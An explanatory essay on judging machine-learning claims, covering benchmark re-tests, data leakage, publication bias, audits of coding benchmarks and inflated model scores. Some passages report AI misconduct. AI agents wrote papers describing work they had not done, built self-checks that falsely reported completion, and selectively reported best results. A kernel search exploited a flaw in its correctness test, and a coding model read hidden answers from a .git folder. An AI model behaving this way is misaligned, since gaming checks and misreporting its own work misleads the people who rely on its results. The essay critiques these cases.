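The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but no significant gains remained in re-runs. The median gain in the table falls from 3.3 points on the 2024 exam to 1.7 on the 2025 exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this kind of drop as overfitting, meaning that the methods were too closely adapted to familiar tests. They found that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. They may slightly underrate FastCuRL, whose gain on the 2025 exam is 2.3 standard errors above zero if only run-to-run variation is counted.

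Hochlehnert and colleagues also point out that all the improvements on the 2024 exam fall within the range of scores that DeepSeek's model gets in single runs. Such improvements can still be real, because an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. DeepScaleR's average is only 1.7 single-run standard deviations above the original model's, but the gain is about 3.2 standard errors above zero, so using the single-run range as a cutoff would mean rejecting a real improvement.

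Other choices moved scores by as much as the new methods did. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, shifted scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computers shifted them by up to 8. How good a method looked also depended on which model it was compared with. On MATH500, the Oat-Zero method raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4%, but Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

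Training small models to reason can still work. Those that learned by imitating the written reasoning of larger models improved on both exams. One of them, OpenThinker, scored 30.5% on the 2024 exam and 26.0% on the 2025 exam, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model.

### Code that runs, numbers that recur, advantages that hold

Researchers use the word "reproducible" for at least three different things:

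- The code runs: someone else can download the program and get it to produce output.
- The number recurs: someone else gets about the same score, from the original code or from a new version written from the paper's description.
- The advantage holds: the new method still beats its rivals when all of them get equal care and a fair test.

The optimizer papers show that a gain can be reproducible even when most of it comes from a poorly tuned baseline. A researcher could download the code, train AdamW with the settings from GPT-3, and get exactly the gap that the paper reported. Most of that gap would disappear once someone tuned AdamW.

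Early work focused on whether outsiders could rebuild a method at all. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Raff avoided looking at the original code so that differences between it and the paper could not influence the attempt. This is a stricter test than running the original code, because errors in that code won't automatically carry over. But a successful rebuild doesn't show that the method was better than competing methods.

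Weak comparisons were a familiar problem by then. In their half-joking guide *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning*, Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur (2019) recommend comparing your own carefully tuned model with rivals left on their default settings. Wen and colleagues cite a 2021 re-test of earlier optimizers that had already traced most of the claimed speedups to unequal tuning. The repeated failure is useful base-rate evidence because it suggests that publicizing the problem did not fix it.

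### Leakage in 30 fields

Comparing a method with a fair rival over many runs does not protect against leakage. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University studied leakage in fields that use machine learning as a scientific tool, such as medicine and political science. Their 2023 paper, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, reports that earlier reviews had identified leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. Their running list, on Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, had grown to 648 papers from 30 fields at its last update in May 2024.

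They distinguish eight types of leakage, in three groups. In one group, the researchers fail to keep the training and test data apart, for instance by leaving duplicates in both. In another, the model uses information it shouldn't have, as when software "predicts" high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs. In the last group, the test data don't match the claim, for example because a forecasting model has trained on data from after the events in its test.

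A common mistake is to choose the most promising measurements before setting the test data aside. Suppose a team has 50 patients, half of them ill, and 1,000 measurements of each patient that are pure noise. The measurement that by chance fits the diagnosis best will correlate with it at about 0.46, enough to classify about 70% of the patients correctly. If the team then splits the patients into training and test groups, the measurement will tend to work in both because the team used both to choose it, but it would be right only half the time on new patients.

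The total of 648 includes only papers with leakage, so it is not a base rate. But 20 of the 41 reviews on the list also give the number of papers they examined. Together, these 20 found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The share ranges from 15% in one review of neuroimaging to 100% in two small reviews, with a median of about 55%.

That figure could be too high, because people tend to review a field when they already suspect a problem, or too low, because many reviewers checked for only one or two types of leakage. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call their total of about 650 papers a likely "vast underestimate". The 55% also doesn't measure how much of each score depends on the leak, which can be a little or nearly all of it.

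Kapoor and Narayanan became interested in leakage through papers on predicting the outbreak of civil wars. Some reported well over 90% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, which the pair thought should have sounded impossible for such an unpredictable event. They examined the code of 12 papers and found leakage in four, all of which claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old standard method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better in any of the four.

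Kapoor and Narayanan say nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. A reader who knew how badly experts forecast wars could still have doubted the scores, but would have needed the code to find out why they were so high. Running that code unchanged would have produced the same wrong numbers.

### Why reported accuracy falls as samples grow

A model should become more accurate, or at least no less accurate, as it learns from more data. Published results on diagnosing brain disorders show the opposite, with the highest accuracy in the smallest studies. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, explain this with a model of how a team arrives at a published score. For a sample of n people,

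observed accuracy = A + αn^β + ζ/√n + chance

A is the accuracy with unlimited data. Both α and β are negative, so αn^β is a shortfall from A that shrinks as the sample grows. The term ζ/√n is the boost from overfitting, which a team gets by repeatedly adjusting its model on the same test data. The chance error has a standard deviation of c/√n. A team publishes only if the observed accuracy exceeds a threshold.

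One of their simulations uses A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c = 0.50. If teams publish only results above 80%, those values give the following averages:

| People in the sample | True accuracy | Average of all teams' results | Average of published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 78% | 85% |
| 200 | 76% | 79% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 79% | 81% |

True accuracy rises with sample size, while published accuracy falls. Overfitting alone would leave published accuracy nearly flat, but selection makes it fall because small samples produce more lucky scores above the threshold for publication.

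Saidi and colleagues run the calculation backwards. They look for the curve that would best explain the published scores if the lower ones were missing, and read off its ceiling. They then compared the ceilings for brain scans with later studies of large samples:

| Condition | Estimated ceiling (95% interval) | Large later study | People in that study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84% to 96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
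| Schizophrenia | 73% (70% to 81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80% to 93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The first two results fall within their intervals, but the autism study's result falls well below its own. So the correction can be too weak as well as too strong, and three comparisons are too few to show how large its error usually is. Large studies may also have a harder task, because they often combine patients and scanners from many hospitals, so some of the downward trend could be real rather than a product of bias.

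To use the curve on a new paper, a reader finds the best large study of the same condition with the same kind of data, then estimates how far above that study's accuracy a sample of the new paper's size could score by luck. Suppose a team reports that its software recognises schizophrenia from brain scans with 92% accuracy, based on 55 correct classifications out of 60. If the true accuracy were 80%, as in the large study, a single honest team would do that well about 1.2% of the time, but if 50 teams had tried, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one did. Selection alone could therefore explain the result, and overfitting would make such a score even more likely. Without a test on new patients, 80% is a better estimate of the software's accuracy than 92%. The same accuracy in 2,000 people would be very hard to explain by luck, so the reader would have to decide between leakage,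 an unusually easy group of patients and a real advance.

### Papers written by AI agents

AI agents can now both run experiments and write the paper, which creates a new reference class. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, asked scientists connected with US national laboratories to propose follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups and had to submit a paper with its code and logs for each one. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked each submission against conditions that the scientists had reviewed.

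Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check and none met all of the scientists' conditions. In 90 the paper did not match the code, in 85 some numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper described work the agent had not done. Only two contained hard-coded results presented as computed.

An agent's own checks often missed its mistakes. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but omitted four from the launch program. It then built its completion check from that program's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

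A submission had to satisfy every one of its integrity conditions, about 18 on average, so the 114 failures do not mean that 84% of the agents' results were false. An agent that met each condition 95% of the time, independently, would pass on only about 40% of its papers. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. The best performer, GPT-6 Astra, was also the judge, which is a reason to want a second opinion.

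In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions. It ranked the groups of agents in the same order as the original evaluation, with OpenAI's ahead of Anthropic's and the open models last, but it passed twice as many papers. If that ratio held for all 135 submissions, about 93 would fail instead of 114.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the printed number anywhere in the files would pass 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers. In one paper, an accuracy of 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

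One program for checking reported results compares the words around a number in a paper with the labels in the result files. It repeats this with ten slightly different numbers and certifies the printed one only if it fits better than all ten. People agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But the program certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also correct, so treating uncertified numbers as false would have produced mostly false alarms.

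AI agents also pick their best results to report, as people do. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 study in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and barely disclosed this or didn't mention it. InnovationEval found that little of the claimed improvement remained without this selection.

### How much to take off a new claim

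The table gives a starting reduction for each kind of claim. The reductions overlap because a weak baseline, a lucky run and leakage can all inflate the same score, so it is better to use the one row that fits best than to add several together.

| Kind of claim | What re-tests found | How far the figure carries over |
|---|---|---|
| A new optimizer trains language models twice as fast | 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast for the best kind, from Wen and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues | Well to models of up to about a billion parameters; uncertain for larger ones, and for comparisons by time instead of data |
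| Reinforcement learning improves a small reasoning model by 10 to 15 points | −2 to +4 points for the Open-RS models; about 8 on AIME for the best method that Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested | To small models and short exams from 2025; poorly to larger models |
| A score is the best of five runs | About 1.2 standard deviations too high, or 6 points on a 30-question exam | To any test, if the reader knows how much runs vary |
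| Machine learning predicts an outcome in medicine or social science | Leakage in about 55% of the papers that reviewers examined | To similar prediction studies; not to language-model benchmarks, and it gives no size for the reduction |
| A small study diagnoses a brain disorder from scans | Large studies reached 75% to 91%, depending on the disorder | Only to the same disorder and the same kind of data |
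| An AI agent reports its own research | At least one integrity defect in 84% of papers, from Lee and colleagues, but in 27% for the best agent | To unsupervised agents of mid-2026 under a strict check; newer agents need a new count |

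## Two small models reported to match the leaders

Re-running a training method can take weeks of computing, but checking a finished model is much quicker if the developer releases the model or the records of its test. Outsiders did this with two small open models whose developers had announced scores as good as those of the best models. In both cases, the developers later lowered the most striking scores.

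### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the AI writing startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained further to look for mistakes in its answer before finishing. Davison recounts in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* that Shumer called it "the world's top open-source model" and wrote that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested". GPT-4o was then OpenAI's main model.

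The obvious comparison for Reflection was Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer had started from. The table shows Meta's published scores for that model beside Reflection's scores at launch and a month later. The Reflection scores come from VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024).

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Reflection, September | Reflection, October |
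|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.0% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 46.7% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 80.5% | 91% | 89.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0% | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.5% | 90.1% | 87.6% |

The September scores implied gains of 3 to 12 points on six quite different tests from some extra training by a small team. Meta's largest model, with almost six times as many parameters, had scored only 73.8% on MATH. These were good reasons for doubt, but not proof of an error, because a new training method can occasionally help a lot. The GPQA score of 55.3% was another hint, because a single run of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions cannot produce that figure, although a longer version of GPQA can.

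The first re-test took two days. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, found that Reflection's MMLU score matched that of the older Llama 3 70B and was well below that of Llama 3.1 70B, according to OODA Loop's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud*. On this evidence, the extra training had made the model worse.

Shumer blamed a faulty upload of the model. But Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reported that Artificial Analysis also tested Reflection through the developer's private connection and still could not match the announced results. Such a test is limited because the tester cannot see which model is answering. Some users suspected that the service was passing their questions to Anthropic's model, Claude, because some answers seemed to mention it. Four days after the launch, people on X were accusing Shumer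 of fraud. The next day he apologised and wrote that he had got ahead of himself.

Sahil Chaudhary gave a fuller explanation in early October. His company, Glaive AI, had supplied the training data, and Shumer had invested in it. Chaudhary said a bug in the evaluation code had mishandled responses from an outside service and inflated some scores, including MATH and GSM8K. He released the model, the training data and the code, and denied that the service had ever used Claude.

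The corrected scores show much smaller gains over Llama 3.1 70B, although VentureBeat described the scores as slightly lower but still strong. The gain on MATH fell from 11.7 points to 2.8, and the gains on GSM8K and IFEval almost disappeared. The share of wrong answers on GSM8K rose sixfold, from 0.8% to 4.8%.

The bug does not explain everything. Chaudhary's new MMLU score was higher than the original, whereas Artificial Analysis had found no gain. Yuchen Jin, whose company had hosted the model, pointed out that at least four scores had changed, although Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two. A Reddit user added that a month was long enough to train a new model to fit the story. Shumer acknowledged that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", according to The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024). The public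 evidence shows that the September scores were wrong, but not whether the cause was carelessness or deceit.

### IQuest-Coder-V1

On 1 January 2026 IQuestLab, the AI research arm of the Beijing hedge fund Ubiquant, released a family of coding models. It reported that one with 40 billion parameters scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, according to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest coding models at the time, scored 80.9%. The small model was a "Loop" version, which passes its input through the same layers twice, so it does more computing than its size suggests.

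The next table uses scores that Yang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) later collected in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*. The last column gives scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether a model can complete practical tasks by typing commands into a computer.

| Model | Parameters | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30 billion | 51.9% | 23.8% |
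| IQuest-Coder, ordinary version | 40 billion | 70.4% | 33.0% |
| IQuest-Coder, Loop version | 40 billion | 76.2% (first reported as 81.4%) | 33.0% |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 72 billion | 60.4% | 2.3% |
| KAT-Dev-72B-Exp | 72 billion | 74.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 480 billion | 67.0% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | undisclosed | 76.3% | 47.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | undisclosed | 80.9% | 59.3% |

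Other small models had scored much lower. One with 32 billion parameters reached 59% by choosing the best of 16 attempts at each task, according to *DeepSWE Preview*. IQuest's reported 81.4% was more than 20 points higher, though its model was only a little larger.

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real repair to an open-source program. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the repair, and its solution must pass the project's own tests. These projects keep every version of their code in a hidden folder called .git. IQuestLab had used outdated copies of the test environment, in which this folder still contained later versions of the code, including the human repair, and the model looked up the answer there.

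IQuestLab had published step-by-step records of what its model did during the test. Commenters on Hacker News credited a group of people on X with working out the problem and said that anyone who read a few of the records would have seen it. One of the benchmark's maintainers replied that they had already fixed the environment and asked testers to use the latest version. IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and got 76.2%, which it now reports on the model's page with a link to a clarification about its performance.

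The drop of 5.2 points means the model passed 381 tasks instead of 407. The standard error for a score of 81.4% on 500 tasks is √(0.814 × 0.186/500), or 1.74 points, so the drop is almost exactly three standard errors.

That comparison is only a rough guide, because both runs used the same 500 tasks, so neither could have drawn an easier set. A better comparison counts how many tasks changed from pass to fail and how many changed from fail to pass. Suppose that 60 tasks changed, 43 for the worse and 17 for the better. If chance alone decided the direction, about 30 would go each way, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so 43 would be more than three standard deviations too many, and luck is a poor explanation by this comparison too.

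The drop also doesn't show how often the model looked up the answer. The model may have done so on many more than 26 tasks, including some it could have solved anyway.

Leakage through the folder explains only about a quarter of the gap between IQuest-Coder and models of similar size. The corrected score of 76.2% is still 24 points above Qwen3-Coder-30B and level with GPT-5.1, so a reader who doubted 81.4% because of the model's size had the same reason to doubt 76.2%.

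IQuest-Coder looks less strong on Terminal-Bench, where it scores 33.0%, well above Qwen3-Coder-30B but 17 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5. KAT-Dev-72B-Exp has a more extreme gap, scoring 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 7.9% on Terminal-Bench. A small model can evidently do very well on SWE-bench Verified without matching the leaders at other programming work. Yang and colleagues also give two different IQuest Loop models identical scores on three tests in a row, which looks like a copying error.

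Small models sometimes catch up with much larger ones. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reported that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, had scored 52 on an index of several tests run by Artificial Analysis. That was one point below a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. Anyone who rejected every report of a small model matching a large one would have wrongly rejected this one.

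### How often do developers' own scores hold up?

Reflection and IQuest-Coder became well known because their scores were wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often developers' scores are wrong. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, checked scores more systematically. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's reported score on GPQA Diamond with the score from its own test.

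| Model | Reported | Epoch's result | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
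| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No difference was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation seems rare. The table rules out large exaggeration by these developers on this test, on the scale of the 9-point drop in Reflection's MATH score, but it is much weaker evidence against small exaggeration.

Epoch's test counted a difference as significant only if it exceeded 1.96 standard errors, which is 4 to 6 points depending on the model. With a standard error of 2.7 points, the test would detect a score inflated by 3 points only about one time in five. Even if all eight scores had been 3 points too high, the chance that none of the differences would have been significant was roughly one in six.

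Epoch's standard errors are also too large for this purpose. They are close to what the usual formula gives for 198 questions, so they mainly reflect which questions happened to be on the test. But Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so most of that uncertainty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Consistent with this, all eight differences fall within one standard error, which would happen only about 5% of the time if the differences varied as much as the standard errors imply.

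A better way to look for small exaggeration is to average the differences and estimate the error from their spread. For the seven scores that developers reported, the average difference is +1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.1. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. If that score is included, the average is +0.7 and the interval includes zero. So there is some evidence that developers' scores were about a point too high, but it depends on leaving out Mistral.

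A one-point gap could arise without dishonesty, because developers know which instructions and settings suit their own model, while an outside tester usually uses the same ones for every model.

The comparison covers only one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, and one model from each of eight prominent developers. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so people run it in much the same way. Coding tests can vary much more, because the result depends on the tools a model gets and how long it can work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores on that benchmark rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its setup in February 2026. An outside score can therefore be too low, just as a developer's can be too high. Epoch's setup also deletes all code history from after the problem was reported and blocks internet access, which would have prevented the leak in IQuestLab's test.

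Subtracting about a point from a leading laboratory's GPQA score seems reasonable. Epoch's comparison gives little guidance on a startup's first model or a hedge fund's first coding test, which belong to a different reference class.

### True numbers that mislead

Some gaps are much larger than a point even though nobody made a measurement error. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch had developed with OpenAI's funding. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. With a few hundred problems, the standard error of each score is only 2 or 3 points, so chance cannot explain a 15-point gap.

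Both scores could be correct. OpenAI had used an earlier version of o3 and a large computing budget, while Epoch tested the version that customers could use. The set of problems had also changed in the meantime. The higher score shows what OpenAI could achieve at great expense in December, and the lower one is a better guide for someone deciding whether to use the released model. The two are easy to confuse when an announcement gives only the model's name and the score.

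Selection can also mislead on public leaderboards. On LMArena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings. Developers could test several private variants there and publish only the best rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

The top rating among 27 equally good variants is too high, just as the best of several test runs is. If each rating has a standard error of 6 points, the excess averages about 12 points, even though every vote is real and the site has calculated the rating correctly. The excess would disappear if the developer collected new votes for the chosen variant and published a rating based only on those.

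The variants may also differ in quality, and choosing the best is then a sensible way to develop a product. But its rating is useful to customers only if the developer releases it. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high LMArena rating for a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, then released a different version, which ranked far lower. The GPQA score Meta reported for Maverick, however, was within one standard error of Epoch's result. A developer can therefore report a fairly accurate score on one benchmark and a very misleading one on another.

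### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

A faulty benchmark can also make a score misleading. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair tasks from an older set. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. It explains why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

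The first reason was that many tasks rejected correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One task, for example, failed any solution that didn't include a function named "get_annotation", although a programmer could fix the problem without it. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. For one of these tasks, the original repair had fixed three problems, and the model had to fix all three although the description mentioned only one.

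The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is still more than the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI's second reason was leakage through training data. The problems and their repairs are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, but on one of them the model's written reasoning included a detail from the program's later release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, more than IQuest-Coder lost when it could no longer look up the repairs.

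To see whether other companies' models had the same problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) recalled details of some tasks or their repairs. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced the central change in the repair. GPT-5 had access to the correct repairs and might have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. The experiment shows that each model had seen some of the material, but it doesn't measure how many points this added to each model's score.

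OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

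The engineers judged 482 tasks to be sound, but a model that scores 80.3% passes 587, so at least 105 of its passes must come from tasks they considered broken. Tests that accept incomplete solutions could account for up to 69 of these, since the engineers saw this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. To pass most of the others, the model probably had to guess an unstated requirement or remember the original fix.

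OpenAI found less evidence of memorised answers in SWE-Bench Pro than in its predecessor, but the problem remains. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have added footnotes about possible memorisation to their coding scores. He also describes a 2024 study of two older benchmarks, including HumanEval, one of Reflection's six tests. Models in that study did far better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones.

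Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on the cleaner tasks. OpenAI did not release its task-by-task verdicts from either audit, so outsiders cannot calculate that second score.

Memorisation is a particular concern for IQuest-Coder's corrected score. IQuestLab trained the model on the histories of software projects to teach it how programmers change code over time, and the answers to SWE-bench tasks are changes of this kind. Yang and colleagues report that they removed training data that overlapped with common benchmarks. Testing the model on repairs made after its release would show how well that worked, because neither the training data nor the .git folder could contain the answers.

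## Speeds and exam scores above the possible maximum

The 80.3% score on SWE-Bench Pro looked suspicious because engineers had judged only 66% of the tasks to be sound. This kind of check requires only a limit on what any system could achieve, not a record of past results. The limit stays valid as models improve, while a base rate for benchmark gains can be out of date within months. If the limit is correct, a result above it cannot be a real advance, so the reader can look for an error, leakage or a faulty test.

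### Kernels that passed without doing the work

In February 2025 Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, released the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its graphics chips (GPUs). GPUs do most of the calculation in AI, and a kernel is a small program that runs one step of it, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The system generated many kernels, kept the fastest and tried to improve them. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI (Clark 2025, *Import AI 401*).

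Sakana also released the kernels, so outsiders could run them. One user on X measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a bug in Sakana's code.

Sakana then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). In a number of cases, the exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check. This can happen if, for example, a test runs the original program first, leaves the right answer in memory, and then gives the new kernel the same memory for its output. A kernel that does nothing will then seem to have produced the right answer almost instantly.

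This kind of cheating can happen without anyone intending it. A search that keeps the fastest kernels that pass a test will favour a kernel that skips the required computation over any that performs it, so if a flaw in the test lets such a kernel pass, a long search is likely to find one.

In September 2025 Sakana published a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. It showed that kernels could also exploit KernelBench, the public set of tasks Sakana had used, to produce fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Sakana introduced a stricter test, robust-kbench, which runs each kernel under more varied conditions and can also check the backward pass, the part of the calculation needed to train a model.

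Other researchers now screen Sakana's original collection of about 30,000 kernels before using it. For a comparison on 59 tasks, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each task. If a review found that the kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, the researchers rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. They did not run Sakana's kernels themselves, so their comparison relies on Sakana's timings and on the review not missing any invalid kernels.

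### How fast could a kernel possibly be?

A GPU can move only so much data per second between its memory and its processors. Suppose the limit is 3.35 terabytes a second and a kernel has to move 1 gigabyte. That takes at least 1/3,350 of a second, or about 0.3 milliseconds, so a shorter measured time must be an error.

The minimum time for a task also limits the speedup. If the minimum is 0.3 milliseconds and PyTorch takes 0.6, a new kernel can be at most twice as fast. To be 100 times as fast, it would have to finish in 0.006 milliseconds, which would require memory about 50 times as fast as the chip's. In general, a 100-fold speedup on unchanged work is possible only if the original program ran at 1% of the hardware's limit or less. That can happen with very small inputs, when PyTorch spends most of its time starting kernels, but it is unlikely for large, common operations that engineers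 have tuned for years.

A chip can also do only so many arithmetic operations per second. A kernel has to respect both limits:

shortest possible time = the larger of (data to move ÷ memory speed) and (operations ÷ arithmetic speed)

The table applies this to square matrices (grids of numbers) with 8,192 rows and columns, assuming two bytes per number and a chip that can do 1,000 trillion operations a second.

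| Task | Data to move | Operations | Memory limit | Arithmetic limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two matrices | 403 megabytes | 67 million | 0.12 ms | under 0.001 ms |
| Multiply two matrices | 403 megabytes | 1.1 trillion | 0.12 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Multiply, if one matrix is zero except on its diagonal | 268 megabytes | 67 million | 0.08 ms | under 0.001 ms |

Addition can run only as fast as memory allows, but the limit on ordinary multiplication is the time the arithmetic takes. A reader who checked only the memory limit would accept a multiplication time of 0.2 milliseconds, although the arithmetic alone takes more than five times as long.

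The last row shows how the check can wrongly flag a valid result. If one matrix is zero outside its diagonal, a kernel can skip nearly all the arithmetic and finish almost 14 times sooner than any full multiplication could. The limit therefore has to be based on the work the task requires rather than the work the original program did. Similarly, PyTorch may write intermediate results to memory and read them back, while a kernel that combines the steps avoids these extra reads and writes.

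Two other details can make the calculated limit wrong. A kernel that stores numbers in one byte instead of two moves half as much data, but usually loses some precision. Small inputs can also stay in the chip's cache, which is much faster memory close to the processors, especially when a test repeats the same calculation thousands of times. This may affect a test with 20 megabytes of input, but a gigabyte is too large for it to matter much.

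A reader needs the data size, the number format and the time in milliseconds to apply the check, because a speedup alone doesn't show how close the original program was to the limit. Even a kernel that passes the check may not work. If the original program was slow enough, a kernel that does only half the task can look like a believable improvement.

### A perfect score on questions nobody could answer

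An exam also has a maximum possible score below 100% if some of its questions can't be answered. *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, June 2023) reported that GPT-4 could solve every question in a 288-question test drawn from MIT courses in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). None of the questions relied on images. GPT-4 alone scored 90%. The score rose to 93% when the prompt included solved examples, 95% when GPT-4 also reasoned step by step, 97% when it criticised its own answers, and 100% when it also answered in the role of various experts.

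Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, became sceptical within an hour of reading the paper. In *What follows is a critical analysis of "Exploring the MIT Mathematics…"*, they reported that a significant part of the test set was contaminated. They found 10 questions that could not be answered as given, according to Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT 4 Can't Get an MIT Degree* (2023). A question is unanswerable if, for example, it asks about a circuit from an earlier part that the prompt leaves out.

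Without those 10 questions, the highest possible score is 278 out of 288, or 96.5%. The reported 97% would have required a correct answer to every answerable question, and 100% was impossible without help or faulty grading.

The help came partly from Zhang and colleagues' program, which showed GPT-4 solved examples of the questions most similar to the one being tested. Some of the examples were nearly the same as the test question, so the prompt gave away the answer. The test set also contained 14 duplicates, according to a Chinese account of the critique, Proginn's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑*.

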